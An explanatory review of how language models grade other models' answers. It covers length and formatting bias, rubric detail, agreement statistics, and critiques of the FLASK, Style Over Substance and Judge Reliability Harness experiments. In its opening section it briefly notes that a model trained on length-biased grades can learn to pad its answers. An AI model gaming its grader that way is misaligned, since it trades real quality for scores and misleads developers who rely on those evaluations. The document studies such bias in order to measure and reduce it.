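# Rubric design and the robustness of LLM grading to length and style

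## How language models grade answers, and what robustness to length and style means

Comparing two chatbots on open-ended questions requires judgments on hundreds or thousands of answers, and human raters are slow and expensive. So developers use another language model to grade the answers. They give it a prompt containing the question, the answer and instructions, and ask for a verdict. A model used this way is an LLM (large language model) grader, which many researchers call an "LLM judge". The practice spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another.

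Zheng and colleagues also found that some graders picked an answer only because it was longer. If padding or bullet points raise grades, the grades can misrank models, and a model trained on them can learn to pad. One remedy is to correct for length statistically after grading. Another is to have the grader score separate criteria instead of giving one overall score, in the hope that length and polish will affect the scores less.

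### What goes in and what comes out

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes LLM grading as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the item to grade, C is the context (the prompt template and any earlier conversation), ⊕ joins the two, and P is the model's probability distribution over the text that follows. E is the evaluation, which may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. A score of 4 from an LLM grader is therefore a continuation of a text, so anything in that text can change the score.

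*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) splits the prompt for a grader that returns a number into four parts: a task description, the question with its answer, an optional reference answer (a known good answer to compare against), and a rubric (the written standard for the grade). The template describes what each whole number from 1 to 5 means and asks for written feedback followed by one of those numbers. Including a reference answer can greatly reduce grading errors. On ten mathematics questions, each tried with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with Zheng and colleagues' default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

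The grader can score one answer at a time or compare two and pick the better one. Comparison detects small differences, and Gu and colleagues report that models agree more closely with human raters when comparing than when scoring. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (10 systems make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950), and the order of the two answers can affect the result, so careful experimenters run each pair in both orders. Scoring avoids both problems, although scores change more than comparison results do when the grading model changes. Scoring is also the natural choice when an answer's absolute quality matters, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) argues for rubric-based grading and feedback to students.

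### One answer, graded three ways

A grader might be given the question "Why does salt melt the ice on a winter road?" and this answer: "Salt dissolves in the thin film of water on the ice and lowers its freezing point, so the ice melts even below 0 °C. It works however cold it gets." The last sentence is false because ordinary salt stops working at about −21 °C. The scores below are invented, but a sensible grader might give them.

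| Method | What the grader must decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grading | How good is the answer, from 1 to 5? | 3 |
| Skill-specific rubric | How good are its factuality, completeness, conciseness and readability, each from 1 to 5? | 3, 4, 5, 5 |
| Instance-specific checklist | Does it mention that salt dissolves in surface water? That the freezing point falls? That salt fails in severe cold? | Yes, yes, no |

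The overall score of 3 comes with no explanation. FLASK, a 2023 test set with scales for twelve skills, calls this kind of grading skill-agnostic. The skill-specific rubric identifies factuality as the problem, and a developer can reuse it for any question, but it doesn't give the grader the −21 °C figure. The checklist does, but somebody has to write a new one for every question.

Suppose the answer also had a heading and began with two sentences about how familiar icy roads are in winter. No checklist item gives credit for either addition, but an overall grader might well move to a 4. The skill-specific rubric falls somewhere between the two. Its conciseness score should drop, but its completeness score may rise if the grader mistakes length for coverage.

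*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes three levels of detail: holistic (one judgment), analytic (several scored dimensions) and atomic (yes-or-no items). It also separates generic rubrics, which use fixed dimensions, from instance-specific ones, whose criteria fit one particular task. Skill-specific rubrics are analytic and generic, while the checklist above is atomic and instance-specific. The survey favours rubrics but reports two limitations. Where completeness matters most, a holistic grader with a detailed rubric can beat an atomic one, because a list of small checks makes a large omission harder to notice. Model-written rubrics also tend to drift towards surface features such as format and length, whose influence they were supposed to keep out.

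### Length that adds content and length that does not

In an experiment, length bias should mean a change in score caused by length itself while the content stays fixed. The definition in *BiasScope* (2026) covers a preference for shorter answers as well as longer ones. Style bias is the same kind of change caused by wording, tone or formatting. Both can be tested with a content-preserving rewrite, which changes an answer's wording, layout or length but keeps its substance. Gu and colleagues caution that changing an answer's length may also change its fluency or style, and this caveat applies to nearly every such test.

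Early evidence came from a test of this type by Zheng and colleagues. They took 23 answers with numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each judged the lengthened answer better in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7%).

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) instead used natural answers, generating 100 for each of three creative-writing prompts. GPT-4 almost always picked the longer of two answers when the gap in word count was large. They noted that this alone doesn't show bias, since the longer answers may have been better, so they also compared GPT-4's choices with human choices between conversations. GPT-4 often agreed with the humans when they had chosen the longer text, but much less often when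 they had chosen the shorter one. Their measure of bias, based on this gap in agreement, was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

Recent associations between length and score also call for caution, because they mix the effect of length with the effect of content. In medical question answering, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that a doubling of length was associated with a rise of 0.59 in rubric score within the same question and grader, but longer answers may contain more medical information. *MM-OPERA* (2025), a test of models that handle images and text, treats a correlation of 0.376 between length and score as a sign of minimal bias, but a correlation of any size has the same problem. Comparisons that humans judge to be ties give somewhat better evidence. When annotators in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) called a comparison a tie and the grader did not, the grader picked the longer answer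 68.7% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from a grader indifferent to length.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tests padding and completeness separately. In 50 pairs, one answer expands the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts, so the right verdict is a tie. In another 25 pairs, one answer is complete and the other is the same text cut to roughly 40% of its length, so the longer one should win. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. On the expanded pairs, it was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. On the cut pairs, all five graders picked the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. The graders that favoured padding could therefore also recognise completeness, and a correction that simply penalised length would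 have removed that ability.

The sets are small. A score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is a surplus of six verdicts, and one model wrote all the filler. (Soumik's list of main claims also describes the expansion bias as negative for every model, which contradicts the per-model results; it looks like a leftover from an earlier calculation that confused length with position.)

Formatting had the larger effect in the same experiment. When the content was identical, the share of verdicts favoring text with headings and bullets exceeded the share favoring plain prose by between 0.10 (GPT-4o) and 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the five graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik also tried a rubric with five criteria, which changed agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question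 set, by −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points. None of these changes was significant. This was a weak test of rubrics because the grader gave its verdict in a separate field, and the verdict did not have to match its criterion scores.

Surveys still list both biases as open problems. *Deep Research* (2025), which covers systems that write long research reports, says graders may reward longer responses and particular writing styles. Gu and colleagues ran a small test with 34 items where a preference for length would favour the wrong answer. GPT-4-turbo chose correctly on 31 and GPT-3.5-turbo on 7. More capable models seem less biased, but not free of bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the bias measured with a fixed string of harmless padding was 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

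### Measures of stability and agreement

The simplest measure of robustness is the same-score rate, the share of answers that keep their score after a rewrite that preserves their content. If 83 of 100 answers keep their score, the rate is 0.83. Li and colleagues use its complement, the flip rate, to measure the effect of changes to the prompt. The same-score rate ignores the direction and size of a change, so 17 answers that each gain two points count the same as 17 that each move one point up or down. It also depends on the scale, because a pass/fail grader has fewer scores to move between than a grader with ten levels.

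Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) measures how similarly two raters order a set of answers, from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. If a human ranks four answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and the grader ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8. A grader that scores every answer two points higher than the human does still has a correlation of 1.

Cohen's kappa measures exact agreement beyond what chance would produce:

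κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each grade. Suppose a human and a grader each pass 80 of 100 answers and agree on 84. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Correcting for chance can shrink a large difference between graders. In *MM-OPERA*, the grader has 83.5% accuracy against human ratings on one criterion, with a kappa of 0.65, while Soumik's best configuration has 71.0% agreement, with a kappa of 0.549. They differ by 12.5 points in raw agreement but by only 0.10 in kappa, because chance would give about 53% agreement in the first case and about 36% in the second.

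Plain kappa treats scores of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as scores of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. With the common quadratic weights, a four-point difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from rater differences or noise. It has several versions, which can give different values for the same scores. If a human gives three answers scores of 1, 2 and 3 and the grader gives them 3, 4 and 5, the ICC for consistency is 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.33.

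### Why stability alone proves little

A grader that gives every answer a 3 has a same-score rate of 1.0, because rewriting an answer never changes its score. It is also useless, because it has no discrimination, the ability to give better answers higher scores than worse ones. If humans give a 3 to 60% of the answers, the grader's raw agreement with them is 60%, but its kappa is 0 because that agreement is no better than chance. Its rank correlation with the human scores is undefined because all its scores are the same.

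A grader can give stable scores when an answer's style changes and still miss changes in its substance. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured graders on invariance, which is stability when only the surface changes, and on sensitivity, which is response when the substance changes. They prove that the two are independent, so a high value on one implies nothing about the other. Among graders with an invariance of at least 0.90, they report 0.945 for invariance and 0.319 for sensitivity. In essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found graders that reproduced their own scores almost perfectly but erred in a direction specific to each model, so averaging many runs makes the score more precise without correcting the error.

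A good grader therefore has to give stable scores when an answer is reworded without changing its content, distinguish better answers from worse ones, and agree with competent humans. Stability is arguably worth checking first, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends for changes in the prompt, because a comparison with human scores is hard to interpret when the grader's scores change with irrelevant wording. But a higher same-score rate doesn't show that a rubric is better unless there is also evidence that the grader can still distinguish better answers from worse ones.

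The human raters' competence matters too, because people also have surface preferences. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites experiments in which fake references and rich formatting swayed humans as well as models. Chen and colleagues fitted predictors that used only surface form, and these reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A grader could therefore match hurried voters fairly well because it also favors long, tidy answers. Agreement is better evidence of sound grading when the human raters know the subject and have had time to check the content.

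## The FLASK experiment: one overall score against per-skill and per-question rubrics

If separate scores protect a grader from padding, padding an answer should change its scores less often under a detailed rubric than under a single overall grade. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having GPT-4 grade the same answers before and after lengthening, using three rubrics: one overall score, a scale for each relevant skill, and a list of points specific to the question. Scores were more stable the more detailed the rubric was, but several features of the test make it hard to say that the detail was the cause.

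### From twelve skills to three scores

FLASK is a collection of 1,740 instructions, each paired with a reference answer. Ye and colleagues (ICLR 2024) took the instructions from 122 existing datasets that cover mathematics, coding, factual questions and open-ended requests. When a dataset had no reference answer, they used one written by GPT-4.

FLASK groups its twelve skills under four headings. Logical thinking covers the robustness, correctness and efficiency of the reasoning. Background knowledge covers factuality and commonsense understanding. Problem handling covers comprehension of the instruction, insightfulness, completeness and metacognition, which here means admitting uncertainty or a lack of information. User alignment covers conciseness, readability and harmlessness.

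Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 pick the three of the twelve skills that mattered most for each instruction, because without a limit it attached near-universal skills such as readability to almost everything. An answer to a logic puzzle therefore need not lose marks for poor paragraphing. GPT-4's picks also depended on the order of the skill descriptions, so the researchers shuffled the descriptions. Human labelers accepted about 95% of the skill choices on a sample of 200 instances.

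Each skill has a rubric that describes each whole-number score from 1 to 5. For logical correctness, a 1 means the final answer is completely wrong and lacks sound reasoning, a 4 means it has minor errors that are easy to fix, and a 5 means it is completely accurate. For factuality, only answers with reliable evidence or citations get a 5, so even a criterion about truth partly rewards presentation.

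GPT-4 receives the instruction, the reference answer, the answer to grade and the three rubrics in one prompt. It writes feedback on each skill before giving the scores. It is also instructed to keep the scores independent of one another, although later work on joint grading of FLASK skills gives reason to question whether graders can do this.

Ye and colleagues also made instance-specific rubrics for 89 instances at the highest difficulty level. GPT-4 wrote up to five subquestions for each instance, each tied to a skill already chosen for that instance. The researchers then manually removed duplicates and any subquestions unrelated to those skills. For the question about salt and ice in the previous section, a subquestion might be whether the answer mentions that salt stops working in severe cold.

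FLASK scores each subquestion from 1 to 5, while the salt checklist allowed only yes or no. A 1 means the answer completely fails to meet the requirement, a 4 means it is about as good as the reference, and a 5 means it is better than the reference. An answer that matches a perfect reference could therefore get a 4.

### The verbosity test

Ye and colleagues took GPT-3.5's answers to the 89 hard instances and prompted GPT-3.5 to make each answer more verbose while retaining its contents. GPT-4 graded both versions with the overall prompt, the skill-specific rubrics and the instance-specific rubrics. The two versions received the same score least often with the overall prompt, more often with the skill-specific rubrics and most often with the instance-specific ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that finer rubrics could reduce bias "to some extent".

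The 89 instances are an unusual place to look for length bias. Nine ask for a chess move that gives checkmate, eight are problems that require a mathematical or scientific theorem, and four ask the model to recognise a digit drawn in text characters. Adding two paragraphs of explanation doesn't correct a wrong chess move, and the grader is given the correct move as a reference. Only 16 of the instances come from Self-Instruct, Koala and WizardLM, three collections of general requests to chatbots, where a grader is more likely to mistake length for quality.

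Ye and colleagues reasonably left two skills, completeness and conciseness, out of the comparison because scores for those skills ought to depend on length. But they had no way to remove the same considerations from the overall score, and they instructed GPT-4 to consider factors including "depth" and "level of detail" when assigning it. A grader that followed those instructions might reasonably give a longer answer a higher score. Part of the gap between overall and skill-specific grading may therefore come from excluding length-dependent criteria only from the skill-specific scores.

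The overall prompt also asks for a rating from 1 to 5 without describing what the numbers mean, while the FLASK rubrics define all five levels. So the skill-specific condition differs from the overall one in at least two ways (separate scores and a description of each level), and either could make the grading more stable. An overall score with a description of each level would have been the natural control.

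Ye and colleagues don't report checking that the rewrites kept their content, so it seems no one did. This matters more than usual because GPT-3.5 often couldn't solve these problems, and a model that expands an answer to a problem it can't solve can easily add a new mistake. In that case, some scores should have changed, and a narrow rubric might look more robust because it misses the mistake. For example, if the longer version of the salt answer added that sand melts ice too, its score on a subquestion about severe cold would stay the same.

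Some scores would also have changed without any rewrite, because GPT-4 can score the same text differently on different runs. Ye and colleagues measured this variation by running GPT-4 three times at a setting that makes its output vary. Agreement between the runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.835 over all skills but ranged from 0.925 for logical correctness to 0.329 for readability. In the verbosity test, GPT-4 did not regrade the unchanged answers, so a rubric that reduced this random variation would raise the same-score rate even if length affected the scores as much as before.

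The paper's definition of keeping the same score also doesn't specify whether an answer's scores are counted separately or must all stay the same. If each of three scores independently has an 80% chance of staying the same, counting them separately gives a rate of 0.80, while requiring all three to stay the same gives 0.51. The reported ordering suggests that they were counted separately, since the stricter count would have put the detailed rubrics at a disadvantage.

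Finally, one model wrote all the answers and the rewrites, and one model graded them. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-4 was the best available grader, but agreement among GPT-3.5, Claude and GPT-4 as graders on FLASK was only 0.471. A result about GPT-4 in 2023 may therefore not hold for another grader. Even for GPT-4, the sample of 89 answers is small enough that a same-score rate of 0.80 would have a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points.

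### Why the number of score levels matters

A small change in a grader's estimate alters the score only when it crosses the boundary between two levels. Imagine a grader with an exact internal estimate of quality between 1 and 5, which it rounds to the nearest permitted score. Padding raises every estimate by 0.2. If the estimates are spread evenly over the range, then

share of scores that change = number of boundaries × shift / range

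Five levels have four boundaries, at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, so the share is 4 × 0.2 / 4 = 20%. Ten levels spread evenly over the same range have nine boundaries, so the share is 9 × 0.2 / 4 = 45%.

| Levels | Boundaries | Scores that change | Same-score rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (pass or fail) | 1 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 9 | 45% | 0.55 |

The bias is the same in every row, so someone who compared a pass/fail checklist with a ten-level overall score could report a large gain in robustness that came entirely from the difference in scale.

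In principle, FLASK avoids this problem because all three prompts use whole numbers from 1 to 5. But the graders may still use the scale differently. If one rubric leads GPT-4 to give mostly 1s and 5s and another leads it to give mostly 3s and 4s, the estimates will lie at different distances from the boundaries.

That is possible here because Ye and colleagues found lower scores overall under the instance-specific rubrics. They attribute this to the stricter, more specific requirements. The wording of the scale may also contribute, since a 5 requires an answer better than the reference.

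Lower scores could raise the same-score rate through a floor effect. Suppose a rewrite moves a score up one level in 10% of cases and down one level in 10%. A score of 3 then stays the same 80% of the time, but a score of 1 can't fall, so it stays the same 90% of the time. If half the scores are 1s and the rest are in the middle, the overall rate is 85%, even though the grader's estimates are just as unstable. A score of 1 also covers every degree of failure, so padding can slightly raise the grader's estimate of a very bad answer without changing its score.

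A ceiling can also keep scores the same. On the hard set, GPT-3.5 averaged 4.75 for readability under the skill-specific rubric, so at least three-quarters of those scores must have been 5s, which padding could not raise. The lower scores under the instance-specific rubrics could therefore have raised the same-score rate by moving scores to the floor, or lowered it by moving them from the ceiling to the middle of the scale. A floor effect is most plausible for logical correctness, where GPT-3.5 averaged only 2.30 even under the less strict skill-specific rubric. Calculating the same-score rate only for answers first scored 2, 3 or 4 would test for a floor effect, but Ye and colleagues don't report that breakdown.

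### Length and human agreement, skill by skill

Ye and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence on length. For each skill, they correlated twelve models' average scores with the models' average answer lengths over the whole FLASK set. These correlations appear below, beside the agreement among human raters and the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the humans' scores.

| Skill | Length and score, across models | Agreement among humans (alpha) | GPT-4 and humans (Pearson) |
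|---|---|---|---|
| Logical robustness | 0.239 | 0.569 | 0.780 |
| Logical correctness | 0.147 | 0.730 | 0.896 |
| Logical efficiency | 0.148 | 0.500 | 0.640 |
| Factuality | 0.395 | 0.424 | 0.747 |
| Commonsense understanding | 0.380 | 0.562 | 0.816 |
| Comprehension | 0.478 | 0.296 | 0.575 |
| Insightfulness | 0.763 | 0.363 | 0.587 |
| Completeness | 0.737 | 0.467 | 0.656 |
| Metacognition | 0.412 | 0.581 | 0.827 |
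| Readability | 0.468 | 0.089 | 0.223 |
| Conciseness | −0.725 | 0.296 | 0.507 |
| Harmlessness | 0.540 | 0.552 | 0.755 |

As one would expect, models that write more score higher for completeness and lower for conciseness, and length has little to do with whether their final answers are correct. Ye and colleagues plot the contrast between completeness and logical correctness and take it as a sign that scoring each skill separately reduces verbosity bias.

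Each correlation is based on twelve models, which may be too few to justify relying heavily on these figures.

With so few data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 in size to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, and only those for insightfulness, completeness and conciseness do. There is also no matching correlation for overall grading, so the figures can't show that scoring skills separately reduced the influence of length. Logical correctness may have less to do with length than completeness does. Insightfulness correlated with length even more strongly than completeness did, yet it stayed in the verbosity test.

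The human scores come from ten students at KAIST, the South Korean university where Ye and colleagues work. They graded the answers of four models (GPT-3.5, Bard, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B) to 200 instances, with three students on each instance. Their agreement was weakest on readability, where the alpha of 0.089 is barely above what chance would produce. This may be partly because the answers varied little in readability. GPT-4 gave eight models average readability scores between 4.57 and 4.86 on the whole set, and when nearly every answer reads well, small disagreements between graders outweigh the differences between answers. With agreement this low, the human scores can't be used to judge whether a readability score that rises after a change of layout reflects bias or a real improvement.

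Across all skills, the Spearman correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human scores was 0.641 with overall grading and 0.680 with FLASK. The correlation rose slightly more for the weaker graders, from 0.360 to 0.424 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.352 to 0.432 for Claude, although GPT-3.5's Pearson correlation didn't improve (0.450 against 0.449).

These gains are modest, and the method of comparison favours FLASK. The students scored individual skills with the FLASK rubrics, so GPT-4 used the same criteria as the students only in the FLASK condition. Ye and colleagues compared overall grading with the students' scores by assigning the single overall score to every skill. If a student gave an answer a 5 for readability and a 2 for factuality, the overall score could not match both.

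Removing the rubric text from the FLASK prompt lowered GPT-4's correlation from 0.680 to 0.646, almost the level of overall grading. Separate scores without written standards thus added almost nothing, even though the comparison favored them. Without the written rationale, the correlation was 0.634. Without the reference answer, it was 0.516, a drop nearly five times as large as the one from removing the rubric. The reference answer seems to have mattered far more than the detailed scale, and the later experiment with national examination questions provides further evidence on this point.

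Ye and colleagues didn't collect human scores under the instance-specific rubrics for the whole set, because of the time and cost. So these rubrics have the least evidence that their scores track quality, even though they have the highest same-score rate. The skill-specific rubrics have that evidence, but they didn't eliminate style preferences. For some skills, GPT-4 appeared to favour GPT-3.5's writing style over Bard's, and the human raters did not.

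### Rating accuracy separately from helpfulness and language

In *Style Over Substance*, from the same month as FLASK, Wu and Aji (2023) avoided the need for a human standard by planting the errors in advance. They chose 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge and had GPT-4 write six types of answer to each, in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. The types were a correct answer, one with a single minor factual error, one with several minor errors, one with several major errors, and two factually correct answers written in the style of English learners, one with spelling mistakes and the other with serious grammatical mistakes. The researchers reviewed all the answers by hand and edited those that didn't fit their type.

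The graders compared every kind of answer with every other kind, in both orders, which makes 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If answer types A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 100 points gives 0.64. GPT-4 first made one overall choice per pair. Then it chose separately for accuracy, helpfulness and language, with either a prompt for each or a joint prompt for all three.

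| Answer type | Overall | Accuracy, separate prompt | Accuracy, joint prompt | Helpfulness, separate prompt | Language, separate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1482 | 1200 | 1284 | 1384 | 1415 |
| Correct, 50 words | 1096 | 1158 | 1146 | 1009 | 1199 |
| One minor error, 100 words | 1415 | 1120 | 1221 | 1378 | 1334 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1206 | 993 | 1054 | 1248 | 1200 |
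| Several major errors, 100 words | 861 | 794 | 805 | 926 | 995 |
| Spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1213 | 1139 | 1178 | 1196 | 1051 |
| Grammatical mistakes, 100 words | 771 | 1018 | 911 | 908 | 560 |

Under overall grading, GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor factual errors 110 points above short answers with none. When it judged accuracy alone, it rated the short, correct answers 165 points higher. Its accuracy ratings also fell steadily as the errors became more numerous or more serious, so it was less affected by length and could still distinguish more accurate answers from less accurate ones.

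The preference for length remained. The gap between the long and short correct answers was 386 points overall, 42 for accuracy, 375 for helpfulness and 216 for language. Averaged over all six types, the gap was about 316 points overall, 88 for accuracy and 347 for helpfulness. Accuracy ratings have a narrower spread in general, which explains some of the difference, but the length gap for accuracy is smaller even in proportion to that spread. Averaging the three ratings into a total restores much of the length effect.

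It is less clear here than in the FLASK test whether that effect is a bias. A 50-word answer usually contains less information than a 100-word one, and the definition of helpfulness includes depth. Wu and Aji's overall prompt, like the one in FLASK, mentions the level of detail. Their accuracy results are easier to interpret, since leaving out a detail doesn't make the remaining statements false.

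Language affected the accuracy ratings too. The answers with grammatical mistakes contained no planted factual errors, yet GPT-4 rated them 182 points below the correct answers for accuracy, and below answers that did contain a minor error. This looks like a halo effect, in which a grader's general impression affects scores for criteria it should judge separately. The evidence is imperfect because GPT-4 wrote each type of answer separately instead of adding mistakes to the correct text, and because broken grammar can obscure what a sentence claims.

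The joint prompt made both problems worse, although it included an instruction to judge each dimension independently. The accuracy gap between long and short correct answers grew from 42 points to 138, and the gap between correct and ungrammatical answers grew from 182 to 373. GPT-4 now rated the long answers with one minor error as more accurate than the short answers with none. For this reason, Wu and Aji used separate prompts for their main results. FLASK had GPT-4 score all three skills in one reply, so its skill scores may have influenced one another in the same way.

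Human raters benefited less from separate ratings. Crowd workers hardly distinguished the answer types even when asked about accuracy alone. Among the 20 expert annotators, the gap between long and short correct answers was 133 points overall and 140 for accuracy, so rating accuracy separately did not shrink it. But the experts' overall ratings come from a sample of only 200 comparisons, and their agreement with GPT-4 was close to chance (a kappa of 0.09).

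FLASK kept the content nominally fixed but reported only one stability figure for each kind of rubric. Wu and Aji reported results for each dimension, but the content of their answers varied with length. A study that avoids both limitations needs pairs of answers with the same substance and separate results for each criterion. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) introduces such a benchmark for scientific ideas, with controlled changes in presentation, and notes that earlier studies had not systematically examined how these changes affect scores on individual dimensions.

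## Stress tests with paraphrased, reformatted and padded answers

FLASK's verbosity test used only one kind of rewrite, apparently with no check that it preserved the content. The Judge Reliability Harness, a free tool from the RAND Corporation, produces several kinds of rewrite for any set of answers and checks the rewrites before grading. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) used it to test four graders released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Every grader had a rubric, so the results show how much rewriting still affects graders that have one. Measuring whether the rubrics helped would require testing different rubrics on the same rewrites.

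### What the harness changes

The harness has a model rewrite an answer whose grade is known. Paraphrasing the answer or changing its layout or length should not change the grade. A label flip alters the substance, so the grade should change too.

Suppose a rubric passes an answer about salt and ice if the answer gives the right mechanism and the right temperature limit. The original answer passes: "Salt dissolves in the film of water on the ice and lowers its freezing point. Below about −21 °C it stops working."

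| Change | New version | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Once salt has dissolved in the water film, that water freezes at a lower temperature. The effect ends at roughly −21 °C." | Pass |
| Layout | The same words, with a blank line between the sentences | Pass |
| Longer | The same two sentences, plus "In other words, salty water stays liquid at temperatures where pure water would freeze." | Pass |
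| Shorter | "Dissolved salt lowers the freezing point of the surface water, down to about −21 °C." | Pass |
| Label flip | "Salt dissolves in the film of water on the ice and raises its freezing point. It works however cold it gets." | Fail |

The layout changes involve only white space: blank lines between paragraphs, clusters of spaces within lines, or indents. They don't include the headings and bullets that swayed most of the graders in Soumik's experiment. The harness also submits unchanged copies of each answer to measure how often a grader's verdict varies when the answer stays the same.

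### Checking that a rewrite is harmless

Dev and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the rewrites and Gemini 3 Pro check that each one deserved its intended grade. Two of their benchmarks concern dangerous requests, and when Gemini 3 Pro returned a safety error on these, GPT-4o mini checked its own work instead. Human reviewers then accepted the rewrites without edits on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, which consists of agent transcripts (records of a model carrying out a task in many steps), they had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts into which GPT-4o was supposed to insert a violation. Dev and colleagues blame this mainly on GPT-4o's safety training.

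Errors in purely automatic methods can be harder to notice. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) used a software library to alter students' short science answers, then graded them with Qwen 2.5-72B, a rubric and a reference answer. Paraphrasing had almost no effect on accuracy. Replacing words with synonyms reduced it most, and adding words that should make no difference also reduced it. But in two answers that the grader had wrongly failed after a synonym swap, the researchers found that a swap could change the meaning or break the grammar. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore have come from correctly grading a worse answer.

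A model told to lengthen a text may shorten it instead. In Soumik's set of 50 expansions, 16 were shorter than the originals. Soumik kept them and scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer, so about a third of the pairs don't test the expansion the prompt asked for.

The best safeguard is to have people compare the two versions in each pair. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six computer science students rated 250 pairs with a verbosity rewrite and 250 with a change of sentiment. They rated factual consistency, logical coherence and overall quality separately on a five-point scale, where 3 meant that the two versions were equivalent. Separate ratings can show that a rewrite has kept the facts but damaged the argument, which can't be seen from a single accept-or-reject decision.

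### Which changes moved the scores

The harness results cover three benchmarks with ordinary text answers. PERSUADE contains argumentative essays by American school students, which the graders score from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain answers to harmful requests, which the graders mostly judge with a yes or no. FORTRESS covers only national security and public safety. The figures below are the percentages of verdicts that matched the expected grade, averaged over the four graders.

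| Change | PERSUADE (1–6) | HarmBench (yes/no) | FORTRESS (yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unchanged copies) | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Blank lines | 35.0 | 61.7 | 72.5 |
| Spaces within lines | 52.5 | 55.0 | 82.5 |
| Indents | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Shorter | 47.5 | – | 72.5 |
| Label flip | – | 63.3 | 50.0 |

(Dev and colleagues number the three layout tests without naming them in their results; the labels here follow the order in which they describe them.)

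These rates compare each score with the expected score, not with the score the original essay received. If a grader gives both an essay and its rewrite a 3 when the expected score is 4, the harness counts a failure even though the score didn't change. The row for unchanged copies shows how often graders miss the expected score without any rewriting, so the effect of a rewrite is the difference from that row.

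Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more damage than wording changes. This holds on HarmBench, where indents caused an 18-point drop while paraphrasing and lengthening caused none. On FORTRESS, wording changes did more damage. Paraphrasing caused a drop of 26 points and lengthening a drop of 18, while extra spaces and indents caused drops of 3 or less. On PERSUADE, only blank lines did worse than no change, by 2.5 points, or one verdict in 40.

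The PERSUADE scores look worse for essays with added blank lines when measured by average distance from the expected score. Graders were off by an average of 0.8 points on unchanged copies, 1.3 on copies with blank lines and 0.5 on copies with extra spaces. Paraphrased essays had the highest share of exact matches but an average error of about 0.95 points, so when graders missed the expected score on a paraphrase, they missed it by more than two points on average.

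These results come from about ten answers per test, though the HarmBench set seems to have had 15, since its percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth. Adding extra spaces within lines appears to have raised accuracy on PERSUADE by 15 points. Extra spaces can hardly help anyone grade an essay, so a 15-point difference in this table may well be chance.

The small samples also weaken the paper's other main conclusion, that graders are robust on yes-or-no verdicts and fragile on the six-point scale. Guessing gives 50% with two options and 17% with six, and the PERSUADE figures were low before any rewriting. Compared with unchanged copies, the drops were larger on the two yes-or-no benchmarks. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the theoretical expectation that finer scales are more sensitive. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa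 from 0.51 to 0.34, but these figures measure agreement with human labels, which can fall without grades becoming less stable.

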